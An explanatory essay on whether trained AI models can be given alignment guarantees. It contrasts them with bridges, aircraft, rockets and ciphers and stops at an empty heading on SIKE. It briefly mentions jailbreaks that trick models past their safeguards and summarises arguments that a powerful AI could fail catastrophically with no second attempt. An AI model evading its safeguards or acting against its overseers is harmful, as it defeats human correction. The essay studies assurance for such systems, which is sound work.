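# Whether alignment guarantees are possible for trained rather than designed AI systems

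## What does it mean to say that AI systems are trained rather than designed?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The output depends on stored numbers called parameters, or weights, and the largest networks have trillions of them. Engineers write a second program that repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the network does well on a large body of examples, rather than choosing the numbers themselves. This process is called training, and all the language models behind today's chatbots are made this way.

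A trained system is one whose internal structure was found by an optimisation process running on data. A bridge, a rocket or an ordinary accounting program is designed, meaning that people specified its parts and their purposes before anyone built it. The difference matters for AI alignment, which means that an AI system reliably acts as its developers and users intend, in new situations as well as familiar ones. Someone certifying a bridge can appeal to the reasons for its parts. It is much less clear what someone certifying a language model could appeal to, and researchers disagree about whether anything could serve as a substitute for those reasons.

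### What developers choose

Developers still decide a lot about a large network. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model from a South Korean government project. The model has 688 billion parameters in 61 layers, or successive stages of computation. Sixty of the layers contain "experts", sub-networks of which only some run at a time, so about 33 billion parameters are active at once. The model also has 64 attention heads, which let it draw on other words in a text when it processes the current one.

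This layout is the architecture. Developers also choose the data, the objective (a formula that scores how wrong the network's outputs are) and the procedure that uses the score to adjust the parameters. For a language model, the basic objective is to predict the next word in a piece of text. Researchers don't know how to choose good parameter values in advance, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, so they start with random ones and run the prediction task trillions of times. Trott's *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* describes some of the later rounds of training, in which developers train the model to follow instructions, give it feedback from people and reward it for working through hard problems step by step.

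The A.X K2 team explains its design choices by their effects on training and cost. It added one component to make training more stable, and it settled on 64 attention heads partly because that makes the finished model cheaper to run. These reasons do not explain how the model will get from a medical question to an answer, because the team did not decide that.

Older machine-learning systems left less to training. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) recount that engineers used to write by hand the part of an image classifier that turned raw pixels into useful measurements, and only the last stage learned from data. In a deep network, training produces the intermediate stages too. The early layers of an image network typically come to detect edges, later layers arrangements of edges, and even later layers the parts of familiar objects. These layers "are not designed by human engineers". Edge detectors,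 for example, develop during training because they help reduce the network's error.

### One step of gradient descent, by hand

The usual training procedure is gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges every parameter in the direction that reduces the error. A model with two parameters is enough to show how. Suppose that it predicts taxi fares with the formula

fare = *w* × distance + *b*

and that the training data consist of a single ride, 2 kilometres for €7. Start with *w* = 1 and *b* = 0. The model predicts €2, which is €5 too low, and the squared error is 25.

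The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, each entry giving the rate at which the error would rise if that parameter went up slightly. For *w* it is 2 × (prediction − true fare) × distance = 2 × (−5) × 2 = −20. For *b* it is 2 × (−5) = −10. Both entries are negative, so raising either parameter lowers the error, and raising *w* lowers it twice as fast. Gradient descent moves each parameter against its entry, scaled by a small step size, here 0.05. So *w* goes up by 1 and *b* by 0.5. The model now predicts €4.50. Repeating the step gives:

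| Step | *w* | *b* | Predicted fare (€) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.50 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 5.75 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 0.875 | 6.38 | 0.39 |
| In the limit | 3 | 1 | 7 | 0 |

The procedure ended at 3 and 1 because of where it began, not because anyone chose those numbers. A rate of €2 per kilometre with a fixed charge of €3 fits the ride equally well, and so does €3.50 per kilometre with no fixed charge. All three versions give the same fare for a 2-kilometre ride, but for a 10-kilometre ride they give €31, €23 and €35. Going from 2-kilometre to 10-kilometre rides is a small example of distribution shift, a change between the situations in which a system was trained or tested and those in which people use it.

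The taxi model has only two parameters, so one more ride of a different length would determine both. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a Chinese model from 2026, has 2.8 trillion, but training it uses the same kind of arithmetic. Each step takes a small batch of examples and works backwards through the layers from the error at the output to compute a gradient with one entry for every parameter. LeCun and colleagues report that large networks nearly always reach solutions of very similar quality, whatever parameter values they start from. Quality here means average error, so two networks with the same average error can still differ on a particular input, as the taxi models do.

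At this scale, the individual numbers lose their meaning. In the taxi model, *w* is a price per kilometre because a person wrote a formula in which it multiplies kilometres. The architecture of a language model determines only which unit's output each parameter multiplies and which unit receives the result. Moonshot has put the weights online, so anyone can read them, but reading one per second would take about 89,000 years and would not reveal what the numbers mean.

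Researchers can also record a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it turns a particular input into an output. Activations change with every input, while parameters stay fixed as the network runs. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compares the parameters to a compiled computer program and the activations to its memory. Together, the parameters and activations form a complete record of the computation, but researchers still cannot tell from that record how the network will respond to the next prompt.

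### Deep Blue and the word "grown"

Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also contained a lot of numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute contrast it with trained AI systems in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Deep Blue's engineers could have said exactly what every number in the program meant, as well as every number it generated while running. They could also have predicted, with some confidence, how changing a number would change the play.

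That is a smaller claim than it may sound. Deep Blue's builders could not foresee its moves; if they had been able to, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. But they knew that the program searched possible continuations, scored the resulting positions by criteria they had written, and picked the move that led to the best score. So they knew why its moves would tend to be good, even in positions that had never come up before.

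In 2024 people noticed that well-known language models, when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, answered 9.11. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how researchers at the laboratory Transluce examined the activations of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as it gave this answer. Some of the strongest activations were ones that usually accompany dates, the attacks of 11 September or Bible verses, and 9.11 comes after 9.9 in a calendar or a book of the Bible. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. No engineer had designed the model to use these associations when comparing numbers, and finding the fault took months of ingenuity that a bug in a five-line program would not have needed.

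This is why some people in the field describe neural networks as grown. "We don't program, we don't make them, we grow them," Olah says in the same interview. In his analogy, developers supply the architecture, which acts as a scaffold, and the objective, which acts as a light to grow towards. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeats Olah's remark that these systems are "grown more than they are built." Yudkowsky and Soares titled a chapter of their book "Grown, Not Crafted."

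The metaphor is limited because researchers can read and alter every parameter of a network, whereas a gardener cannot read or rewrite every cell of a tomato plant. Trott, who has mixed feelings about the comparison, objects that it does not convey exactly what people fail to understand. In Trott's account, developers know what they trained a model to do but not which other abilities will appear along the way, and they know the values of the parameters but not how those values produce the behaviour. Trott imagines engineers training a machine of cogs and levers to emit certain patterns of exhaust fumes, then finding to their surprise that it has also learned to drive.

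Some people deny that there is any such gap. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI models, and it later told the UK Parliament the same. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, one of the firm's partners admitted, when pressed, that this was untrue. An anonymous reviewer of one of Trott's manuscripts also thought further research unnecessary because the field already knows, more or less, how these models work. The reviewer is right that every operation in the network is known and simple, but knowing the operations doesn't explain how the model works, just as a description of the quantum fields in a car's differential wouldn't teach a mechanic how the differential works.

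### What would count as a guarantee

A guarantee is a justified claim that a stated property holds for all inputs in a stated range, or fails with at most a stated probability, under stated assumptions. People use the word "guarantee" for assurances of very different strengths, and the taxi model is simple enough to illustrate four of them.

If *w* = 3 and *b* = 1, we can prove that the model never predicts a negative fare, because the predicted fare for any distance from zero upwards is at least €1. This proof covers rides that nobody has taken yet. A bound on a probability is weaker. If at most one ride in a hundred is longer than 20 kilometres, then at most one prediction in a hundred will exceed €61, but this bound is only as reliable as the assumption about ride lengths.

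Someone could instead compare the model with the meter on 500 rides and find that it came within a euro on 490 of them. This is statistical evidence from tests. To turn it into a bound, they would have to allow for luck and assume that future rides will resemble those 500. A driver with thirty years' experience could also look at the formula and say it is about right, which is expert judgement. Neither the test result alone nor the driver's judgement, however good, is a guarantee.

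All of this requires a specification, a precise statement of the property the system is supposed to have, such as "never predicts a negative fare." "Acts as its developers and users intend" is too imprecise to be a specification, so anyone who wants to prove a model aligned has to replace it with something more exact.

### The argument against guarantees for trained systems

The sceptic's case can be stated briefly using these terms. In it, "strong assurance" means a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

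1. Strong assurance about a system rests on knowing why the system works.
2. Nobody knows why trained networks work, in the sense of knowing which algorithms their parameters carry out.
3. Tests cover only the conditions tested, and use in the world brings others.
4. So nobody can have strong assurance that a trained system is aligned before deploying it.

Amodei comes close to making this argument. Amodei writes that because developers do not understand the internal mechanisms, they "cannot meaningfully predict such behaviors", meaning unintended harmful acts, and so they struggle to rule them out. On testing, Amodei gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. There are a huge number of possible jailbreaks, and developers can learn that one exists only by finding it.

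With most products, a first failure is tolerable because people survive it, learn from it and fix the design. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains that they think a sufficiently powerful AI system would be more like a space probe, whose defects often show only after launch. If no one could correct the failure, the assurance would have to come before deployment.

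Several different groups reject premise 1. Some point to practice. Patients accept anaesthesia because of its record, although Trott counts it among the things people understand less well than toaster ovens. Researchers in formal verification, who write computer-checked proofs that systems meet specifications, argue that a proof about a network's outputs requires the values of its parameters but not an understanding of what they mean. Someone who didn't know that 3 was a price could still follow the proof about taxi fares. Others would leave the network opaque and get assurance from a separate checker that vets each proposed action.

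Some opponents of Premise 2 accept that it is true now but expect it to become false. Amodei, writing in 2025, would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years researchers will have a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models by looking inside them, but Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Eric Ho of the interpretability company Goodfire says he wants to go further and "intentionally design" networks. Other researchers would constrain networks to be readable from the start, and some argue that training already gives developers close control over what they get.

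The dispute over premise 3 is about how far test results from one generation of AI systems apply to the next. Developers could use each generation to help make the next one safe, testing as they go. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system weak enough to test safely is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. Kraus finds no clear reason in their work to expect such a sharp break. If there is no such break, evidence from each generation would still be relevant to the next. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think anyone can count on this, and they propose an international treaty to shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence.

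## What makes engineers trust bridges, aircraft and rockets?

The sceptic's first premise is that strong assurance rests on knowing why a system works. This is appealing largely because designers in physical engineering can give a reason for each part. But designers could also explain every part of the machines involved in some of the best-known engineering disasters, and the people who certify bridges and aircraft don't treat such explanations as sufficient. They also want measured properties of materials, more strength than the expected loads call for, checks by someone other than the designer, and a history of similar structures that haven't failed.

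### The reliability of a girder

A girder fails when the load on it exceeds its strength. Engineers don't know either quantity exactly, because steel varies from batch to batch and nobody knows how heavy the heaviest traffic of the coming decades will be. For much of the twentieth century, they kept the stress in the steel below a fixed fraction of what it could bear. According to the bridge magazine ASPIRE (2008), code writers subjectively chose the safety factors that set this fraction. Few bridges fell, so the factors were evidently large enough, but nobody could say how safe the bridges were.

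Modern codes give each kind of uncertainty its own factor. The engineer multiplies the loads by load factors and the strength by a resistance factor (usually 1 or less), then checks that the reduced strength still exceeds the increased load. In *Bridge Design Specifications* (2024), California's transport department, Caltrans, explains that the oldest method ignored that some loads vary more than others. In *Example Factor Calibration Calculations for Platoon-Permit Loads*, Puckett and Steelman apply the current American factors to a small bridge, using 1.25 for the weight of the structure and 1.75 for traffic, which is harder to predict.

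Suppose engineers calculate that a bridge deck's weight will cause a bending moment (a measure of how hard a load bends a girder) of 1,000 kilonewton-metres. The code's standard traffic adds 800, plus a quarter of that for bouncing vehicles, which brings the traffic's share to 1,000. The girder needs a strength of 1.25 × 1,000 + 1.75 × 1,000 = 3,000 kilonewton-metres. The American resistance factor for steel in bending is 1, so the girder's calculated strength isn't reduced.

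Kulicki, Prucz and colleagues (2007), in *Updating the Calibration Report for AASHTO LRFD Code*, give the statistics behind the American factors. Concrete decks weigh on average 5 per cent more than planned, and steel girders with a concrete deck are on average 12 per cent stronger than the design formula predicts. The heaviest traffic in 75 years comes to about 15 per cent more than the standard traffic, and bouncing adds a tenth. With their figures for the scatter, the girder looks like this:

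| Quantity (kilonewton-metres) | Used in the design | Expected | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1,000 | 1,050 | 105 |
| Heaviest traffic in 75 years | 1,000 | 1,012 | 182 |
| Strength | 3,000 | 3,360 | 336 |

The expected margin is 3,360 − 1,050 − 1,012 = 1,298. Its standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from that average, is √(105² + 182² + 336²), or about 396. The reliability index, β, is the number of standard deviations between the expected margin and zero, here 1,298 ÷ 396 ≈ 3.3. If the margin is normally distributed, the probability that it is negative is about 5 in 10,000 over 75 years.

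Kulicki and colleagues treat strength as lognormal, which makes very weak girders rarer. To compare different distributions, engineers use the general definition of the index in *Reliability*, a chapter of a model code from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS). They calculate the index from the failure probability P as β = −Φ⁻¹(P), where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below a point x standard deviations from its average. With lognormal strength, the girder's failure probability falls to about 2 in 10,000 and its index rises to about 3.6, close to the American target of 3.5. Soltani (2018) also uses that target in *Reliability analyses of interface shear transfer in AASHTO LRFD specifications model*. An assumption about extremely weak girders, which hardly any test will ever include, therefore changes the calculated failure probability by a factor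 of almost three.

BSI's *EN 1990:2002* (2002), the European structural code, sets a target reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary homes and offices, which corresponds to a failure probability of Φ(−3.8), or about 7 in 100,000. The target is 4.3 for a concert hall or grandstand, or about 9 in a million, and 3.3 for a greenhouse, or about 5 in 10,000. Targets also depend on cost. JCSS's *Target Reliability* recommends lower targets for existing structures, because making them more reliable usually costs more than it would at the design stage.

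### What the probability leaves out

BSI calls the probabilities "notional" and warns that the real frequency of failure depends heavily on human error, which the calculation ignores, so none of these figures predicts how many structures will fall down. The Joint Research Centre (2024), the European Commission's scientific service, leaves gross errors to quality control. Under BSI's recommendations, the designer of a barn may check their own calculations, but a separate organisation should check those for a concert hall.

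Other omissions make structures safer than calculated. Engineers round dimensions up, ignore the extra strength that steel gains as it stretches, and often size a whole structure for its most heavily loaded section. The Joint Research Centre calls this "hidden safety" and reports that, gross errors aside, failures generally seem to be rarer than the models predict.

The inputs also involve a lot of judgement. The American traffic figures come from a survey of 9,250 trucks in Ontario, which the code's writers took to represent two weeks of traffic and extrapolated to 75 years. They excluded two extremely heavy trucks as outliers. According to Kulicki and colleagues, there was almost no data on how closely the weights of trucks crossing together are related, so the code's writers relied entirely on judgement. They also had to assume that maintenance would preserve every bridge's original strength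 and that legal truck weights would not rise. If legal weights do rise, that is a distribution shift, and the calculated probability no longer applies.

Engineers accept numbers with such weak foundations because they have compared the results with structures that already stand. BSI states that most of the European factors come from "calibration to a long experience of building tradition" rather than from statistics. The Joint Research Centre cites an international standard under which acceptable failure probabilities should be calibrated against well-established cases with adequate reliability. Engineers learned from experience that ordinary bridges were safe enough, then used probability theory to give new bridges a similar level of safety.

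Even that level varies. A Joint Research Centre study of 20 countries found that the calculated reliability of building parts varied widely with each country's choice of factors, and sometimes fell below the European target. In *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*, Nowak and Iatsko (2017) recalculated the American factors, which were based on statistics from the 1970s and early 1980s.

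### Quebec and Tacoma Narrows

The girder's index covers one way of failing, bending under too much load. It does not include the risk of the structure failing in a way that nobody has listed.

The Quebec Bridge would have had the longest span in the world, 549 metres across the St Lawrence River. On 29 August 1907 the unfinished southern half collapsed within seconds and killed 75 workers. Its designers had lengthened the span without properly recalculating its weight, an error that an independent check could have caught. The bridge's lower members, which acted as columns, buckled because the lattice bars holding their ribs together were too weak. Engineers had done little testing of columns anywhere near that size. The royal commission that investigated the collapse also concluded that nobody yet understood large steel columns well enough to design such a bridge economically, although one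 with much more steel could be safe.

In the weeks before the collapse, inspectors measured a growing bend in one of the bridge's members, while engineers argued about whether it had been bent all along. Afterwards, the American Society of Civil Engineers set up a committee on steel columns, and the US Bureau of Standards tested large bridge columns until they failed. The replacement bridge had far heavier members.

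The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and fell four months later in a wind of about 68 kilometres per hour. Its designers had allowed for the steady sideways push of a much stronger wind. Three engineers who investigated for the federal government, Othmar Ammann, Theodore von Kármán and Glenn Woodruff, found that the bridge met the accepted standards for such static forces. Those standards did not cover how wind and the deck's movement could reinforce each other. As the narrow, shallow deck twisted, its changing angle altered the force of the air on it, and each twist took more energy from the wind than the structure could get rid of. Making the steel slightly stronger would not reliably have prevented the collapse, because the oscillation would have kept growing.

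Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, so engineers were partly relearning a forgotten lesson. The replacement, which opened in 1950, has a deep open truss that lets air through, and engineers tested models of it in a wind tunnel. Such tests are now routine for long suspension bridges.

### One in a billion flight hours

Aircraft designers have to consider many more kinds of failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) classifies failures of equipment such as flight controls and hydraulics by their effects. A "major" failure, which significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. For a "hazardous" failure, which could seriously injure or kill a few people, the limit is about once in 10 million. A "catastrophic" failure, which would kill several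 people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours. The design must also prevent any single failure, however improbable, from causing a catastrophe.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation that British regulators made for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems, or one per 10 million hours. They had no practical way to check that all possible catastrophic failures together stayed below this rate, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each one per billion flight hours. The FAA stresses that the figure is not a target for the accident rate. It has kept the figure because aircraft certified this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

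A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can demonstrate this rate by test flying. Engineers instead estimate it from the failure rates of parts, often with a fault tree. They start from the catastrophe and work backwards to find every combination of failures that could cause it, then calculate the probability of each combination.

In one of the FAA's examples, an aircraft makes 2.5-hour flights, and losing both part A and part B would be catastrophic. Part A fails once in 10 million hours, so its chance of failing during a flight is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Part B fails four times in a million hours, but a failure goes unnoticed until the next check, and checks are 1,000 hours apart, so the chance that it is already broken can reach 4 in 1,000. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is below one in a billion.

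The FAA nevertheless treats this arrangement as non-compliant, because it wants the chance of the hidden failure to be no higher than 1 in 1,000, so that aircraft don't spend too much time one failure away from disaster. Checking part B every 250 hours would meet that limit.

The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. If a fluid leak disables both parts once in 10 million flights, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁷ per flight, a hundred times the calculated figure. Redundancy means having more than one independent way of doing a job, so engineers who install a spare also have to look for shared power supplies, shared sensors, neighbouring pipes and mistakes in a common design. If they cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA counts the set as a single failure.

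Design mistakes don't have a failure rate the way worn bearings do. Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but the FAA accepts that this may be impossible for a complex one. Manufacturers can instead use "development assurance", a planned process for finding and correcting errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product, with more rigour where failure would be worse.

The FAA also considers service experience. For a simple, conventional system, it may accept expert judgement and a good record on other aircraft if the design and operating conditions are very similar. Conversely, meeting the one-in-a-billion figure is not enough if relevant experience shows that the failure can happen.

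### The Comet and the 737 MAX

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Its engineers knew that repeated pressurisation could crack a metal cabin. They had tested sections of the fuselage at twice the normal pressure and believed a cabin strong enough to survive this would be safe from fatigue. One section then withstood more than 15,000 pressure cycles. In 1954 two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean after about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights, killing 56 people.

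Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment put a complete Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurized its cabin to simulate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, including the aircraft's real ones. The fracture began near the corner of a window, where the stress was much higher than the designers had calculated. The earlier test had misled the designers because the double pressure had slightly stretched the metal at the most stressed points, making it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in airliners in service, which had not been treated that way. The FAA now has separate requirements for fatigue and damage in aircraft structures.

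Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. Both involved new software, called MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply into the airflow. Boeing assumed that if the software acted wrongly, pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds. It therefore rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic. The ban on single failures applies only to those with catastrophic effects, so the software could depend on one sensor at a time.

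In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a sensor gave a false reading and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the crew faced several warnings. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' reactions had not reproduced those warnings. Boeing's engineers could have calculated the sensor's failure rate perfectly and still misjudged the risk, because they were wrong about how pilots would react.

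The FAA considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. In a safety analysis, a manufacturer can assume that the crew will respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors. Congress passed a law calling for clearer documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times, and the FAA's 2024 guidance helps implement that law.

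### Ariane 5 and Falcon 9

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. An inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to navigation software reused from Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number grew too large and the navigation unit shut down.

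Engineers understood this program. They had considered seven such conversions and deliberately left three unprotected to save computing capacity, reasoning that those values would stay within limits. They were right for Ariane 4. In effect, they had a guarantee for a stated range of inputs and then used it outside that range. Nobody had tested the unit with Ariane 5's actual trajectory. The rocket's backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The calculation that failed had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

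Ariane 5 nevertheless became a trusted rocket. It flew 117 times before its retirement in 2023, with two complete losses. SpaceX went through a similar process with its Falcon 1 rocket. The first three launches failed between 2006 and 2008, each for a different reason. On the third, leftover thrust pushed the first stage into the second just after they separated. SpaceX lengthened the pause before separation, and the next rocket reached orbit less than two months later.

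A SpaceX Falcon 9 broke apart in June 2015 after a strut inside a tank snapped at about a fifth of its rated load. The margin on paper was generous, but the strut was weaker than the calculation assumed, so SpaceX decided to test the struts individually. Another Falcon 9 exploded on the launch pad in 2016. Falcon rockets then completed more than 300 missions in a row before an oxygen leak caused one to fail in July 2024. SpaceX traced the leak to a cracked sensor line, removed the line and resumed flights about two weeks later.

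A record like that is good evidence that launches rarely fail, but it falls far short of showing a failure rate of one in a billion. SpaceX also had to lose rockets to build that record, which is acceptable when the cargo is satellites and the range is clear of people. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection that a powerful enough AI system might allow no second attempt therefore applies to relying on this kind of learning from failure.

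### How much of the assurance comes from design

The Quebec Bridge, the Comet and the first Ariane 5 all failed even though designers had specified every part, so design alone does not guarantee safety. It does provide a list of parts and their intended jobs, which engineers need to draw a fault tree. They use tested theory to predict the strength of a girder or the growth of a crack. Safety margins cover variation in quantities that engineers already know about, such as the weight of trucks, and sometimes a little more. Failures have repeatedly revealed dangers missing from the calculations, such as the effect of wind on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

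A safe structure can also depend on something nobody designed, such as the ground under a bridge, which engineers know from only a few samples. The Joint Research Centre suggests that the European target index of 3.8 can apply to foundations too. It recommends treating probabilities about the ground as degrees of belief, which engineers can revise when tests or measurements come in. The European code also permits an "observational method", in which engineers monitor the ground and adapt the work to what they find. They can do this because they have a theory connecting a few measurements to how soil carries a load. The sceptic's first premise is therefore more plausible if "knowing why the system works" means having such a theory than if it means having chosen the parts.

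Defenders of the premise can reasonably reply that engineers learned so much from each disaster because they knew how the structure worked. They could learn about every Comet from one fuselage that burst in a water tank, since the others had the same windows in the same alloy and went through the same cycles of pressure. Falcon 1's engineers were able to fix it by changing one timing because they knew what each stage was doing when the two collided. A small model in a wind tunnel can represent a bridge because engineers know from aerodynamics which proportions and frequencies to match.

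The Comet also shows how this reasoning can go wrong. De Havilland's engineers knew the shape and material of their test section, but they did not realise that its earlier overloading mattered. To extrapolate safely, they needed to know which differences between the test and the real aircraft would affect the result.

Developers of language models know the exact layout of the network, much as de Havilland knew the cabin's. But they have no formula for alignment, equivalent to "strength minus load", that they could use to determine which differences between a test prompt and a real one matter. So they can correct a failure they have seen and still not know which other situations would produce the same failure.

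## What makes people trust ciphers and proved software?

Designers can write down every operation in a cipher or computer program, and anyone can run an exact copy. Physical structures are less certain because their materials may be weaker than expected and the ground beneath them may not be fully known. Yet no widely used cipher has an unconditional proof of security, so complete knowledge of a design is not enough to guarantee it.

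### AES and its 25 active S-boxes

The Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES, protects much of the world's internet traffic. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen designed it, and the US standards institute, NIST, adopted it in 2001 after a public competition. The version with a 128-bit key takes 16 bytes of a message (each a number from 0 to 255), arranges them in a 4-by-4 grid and processes the grid in ten rounds. A round has four steps, although the last round omits the mixing:

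1. Replace each byte with another from a fixed table of 256 entries, called the S-box.
2. Shift the rows sideways by different amounts, so that the four bytes of each column end up in four different columns.
3. Mix the four bytes of each column together.
4. Combine the grid with numbers derived from the key.

Differential cryptanalysis is a standard way to attack such a cipher. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for pairs whose difference develops along a predicted path, called a trail. A trail that occurs often enough reveals information about the key. Shifting, mixing and adding the key all have a predictable effect on the difference, so only the S-boxes make the outcome uncertain. An S-box is "active" when the two bytes entering it differ. At most 4 of the 256 possible input bytes turn a given input difference into a given output difference,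 so each active S-box multiplies the trail's probability by at most 4/256, or 2⁻⁶.

Daemen and Rijmen chose a mixing step in which, if a column contains any difference, at least five of its eight bytes (four going in and four coming out) must differ. In any four-round trail, at least one column in round 2 contains a difference, so at least five of its bytes differ. Because of the row shifts, the differing bytes going in came from separate columns in round 1, and those coming out go to separate columns in round 3. The mixing steps of rounds 1 and 3 together therefore handle at least five columns with differences. Each of those columns has at least five differing bytes, and each such byte passes through its own S-box in one of the four rounds, so the trail has at least 5 × 5 = 25 active S-boxes.

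The probability of any four-round trail is therefore at most (2⁻⁶)²⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵⁰. An attacker who encrypted all 2¹²⁸ possible blocks would expect at most 2¹²⁸ × 2⁻¹⁵⁰ = 2⁻²² pairs to follow the trail, so the chance of seeing it even once is at most about one in four million.

A laptop can check the S-box's part in this in a moment, since there are only about 65,000 cases, and the person checking doesn't need to know why Daemen and Rijmen picked that table. IBM designed the S-boxes of DES, an older American cipher, in the 1970s and kept its reasons secret, which made many people suspect a hidden weakness. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. IBM's Don Coppersmith later confirmed that the designers had known about the attack. Outsiders had established that resistance without IBM's explanation, but they first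 had to discover what to test for.

### What the bound leaves out

The figure of 2⁻¹⁵⁰ applies to one trail, but many trails can start and end with the same differences, and an attacker benefits from all of them together. In 2007 Liam Keliher and Jiayuan Sui calculated that the combined probability over four rounds is at most about 2⁻¹¹³, averaged over keys. Both calculations treat the numbers added in each round as independent and random, but AES derives them all from a single key.

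Other kinds of attack don't use differential trails. Some measure how long a computer takes to encrypt. The strongest attacks on shortened versions of AES include "meet-in-the-middle" attacks, which save work by storing intermediate results in an enormous table. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude Mythos Preview made the best such attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still requires the encryption of 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, and it does not extend to all ten rounds. The last three rounds are a safety margin that is probably ample, but nobody can calculate how ample, as was true of bridges before engineers had reliability calculations.

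For any cipher that can be scaled up to longer keys, a proof of security against every possible attack would also prove P≠NP, the famous unproven conjecture that some problems with quickly checkable answers can't be solved quickly. Anyone with a message and its encrypted form can quickly check a guessed key, so if P≠NP were false, there would be a quick method of finding the keys of any such cipher (in the theorist's sense of "quick", which includes some very slow methods). Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability of P≠NP at 96 per cent, after Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved an algebraic relative of it. Even a proof of P≠NP wouldn't be enough to show that a cipher is secure, because it would concern the hardest cases of a problem, and a cipher has to be hard to break with nearly every key.

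### Security reductions

Cryptographers can still prove conditional statements. A security reduction is a proof that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard.

Michael Rabin published an early example in 1979. The public key is a number N, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message *m*, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. Reading the message means finding a square root of that remainder, which is easy for someone who knows the primes. Suppose somebody builds a machine that finds these roots without knowing the primes, and we want to factor 77. We pick 10, whose square leaves a remainder of 23, and feed 23 to the machine. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23: 10, 32, 45 and 67. Nothing about 23 reveals which one we picked, so half the time the machine will return 32 or 45. If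 it returns 32, for example, we subtract 10 to get 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77, and we have factored 77. If it returns 10 or 67, we try again with another number. Breaking Rabin's scheme is therefore at least as hard as factoring.

An attacker can use the same calculation to learn the primes if the owner of the key can be persuaded to take the machine's place and decrypt chosen numbers. Rabin's proof is correct, but it covers only attackers who can't obtain decryptions.

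Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first circulated in 2004, that cryptographers claimed too much for such proofs. Proofs can contain mistakes that go unnoticed for years. In 1994, Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published a security proof for a way of preparing messages for encryption, and people relied on it until Victor Shoup found a gap in 2001. Reductions can also be too loose to mean much at the key sizes people use. If a proof turns an attack into a factoring method that takes 2⁴⁰ times as long, and factoring takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, then the proof excludes only attacks of fewer than 2⁶⁰ steps, which is a number large organisations can manage.

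Oded Goldreich replied in 2006 that it felt ridiculous to have to answer, and accused Koblitz and Menezes of misunderstanding the theory. Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell give a calmer defence in their textbook. They say that a proof is always relative to a definition of security and an assumption, so attackers know to concentrate on those. This answers the complaint about definitions well. It answers the complaint about looseness less well, since a buyer who hears "provably secure" is unlikely to ask whether the proof guarantees anything for a 2048-bit key.

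### The collapse of SIKE

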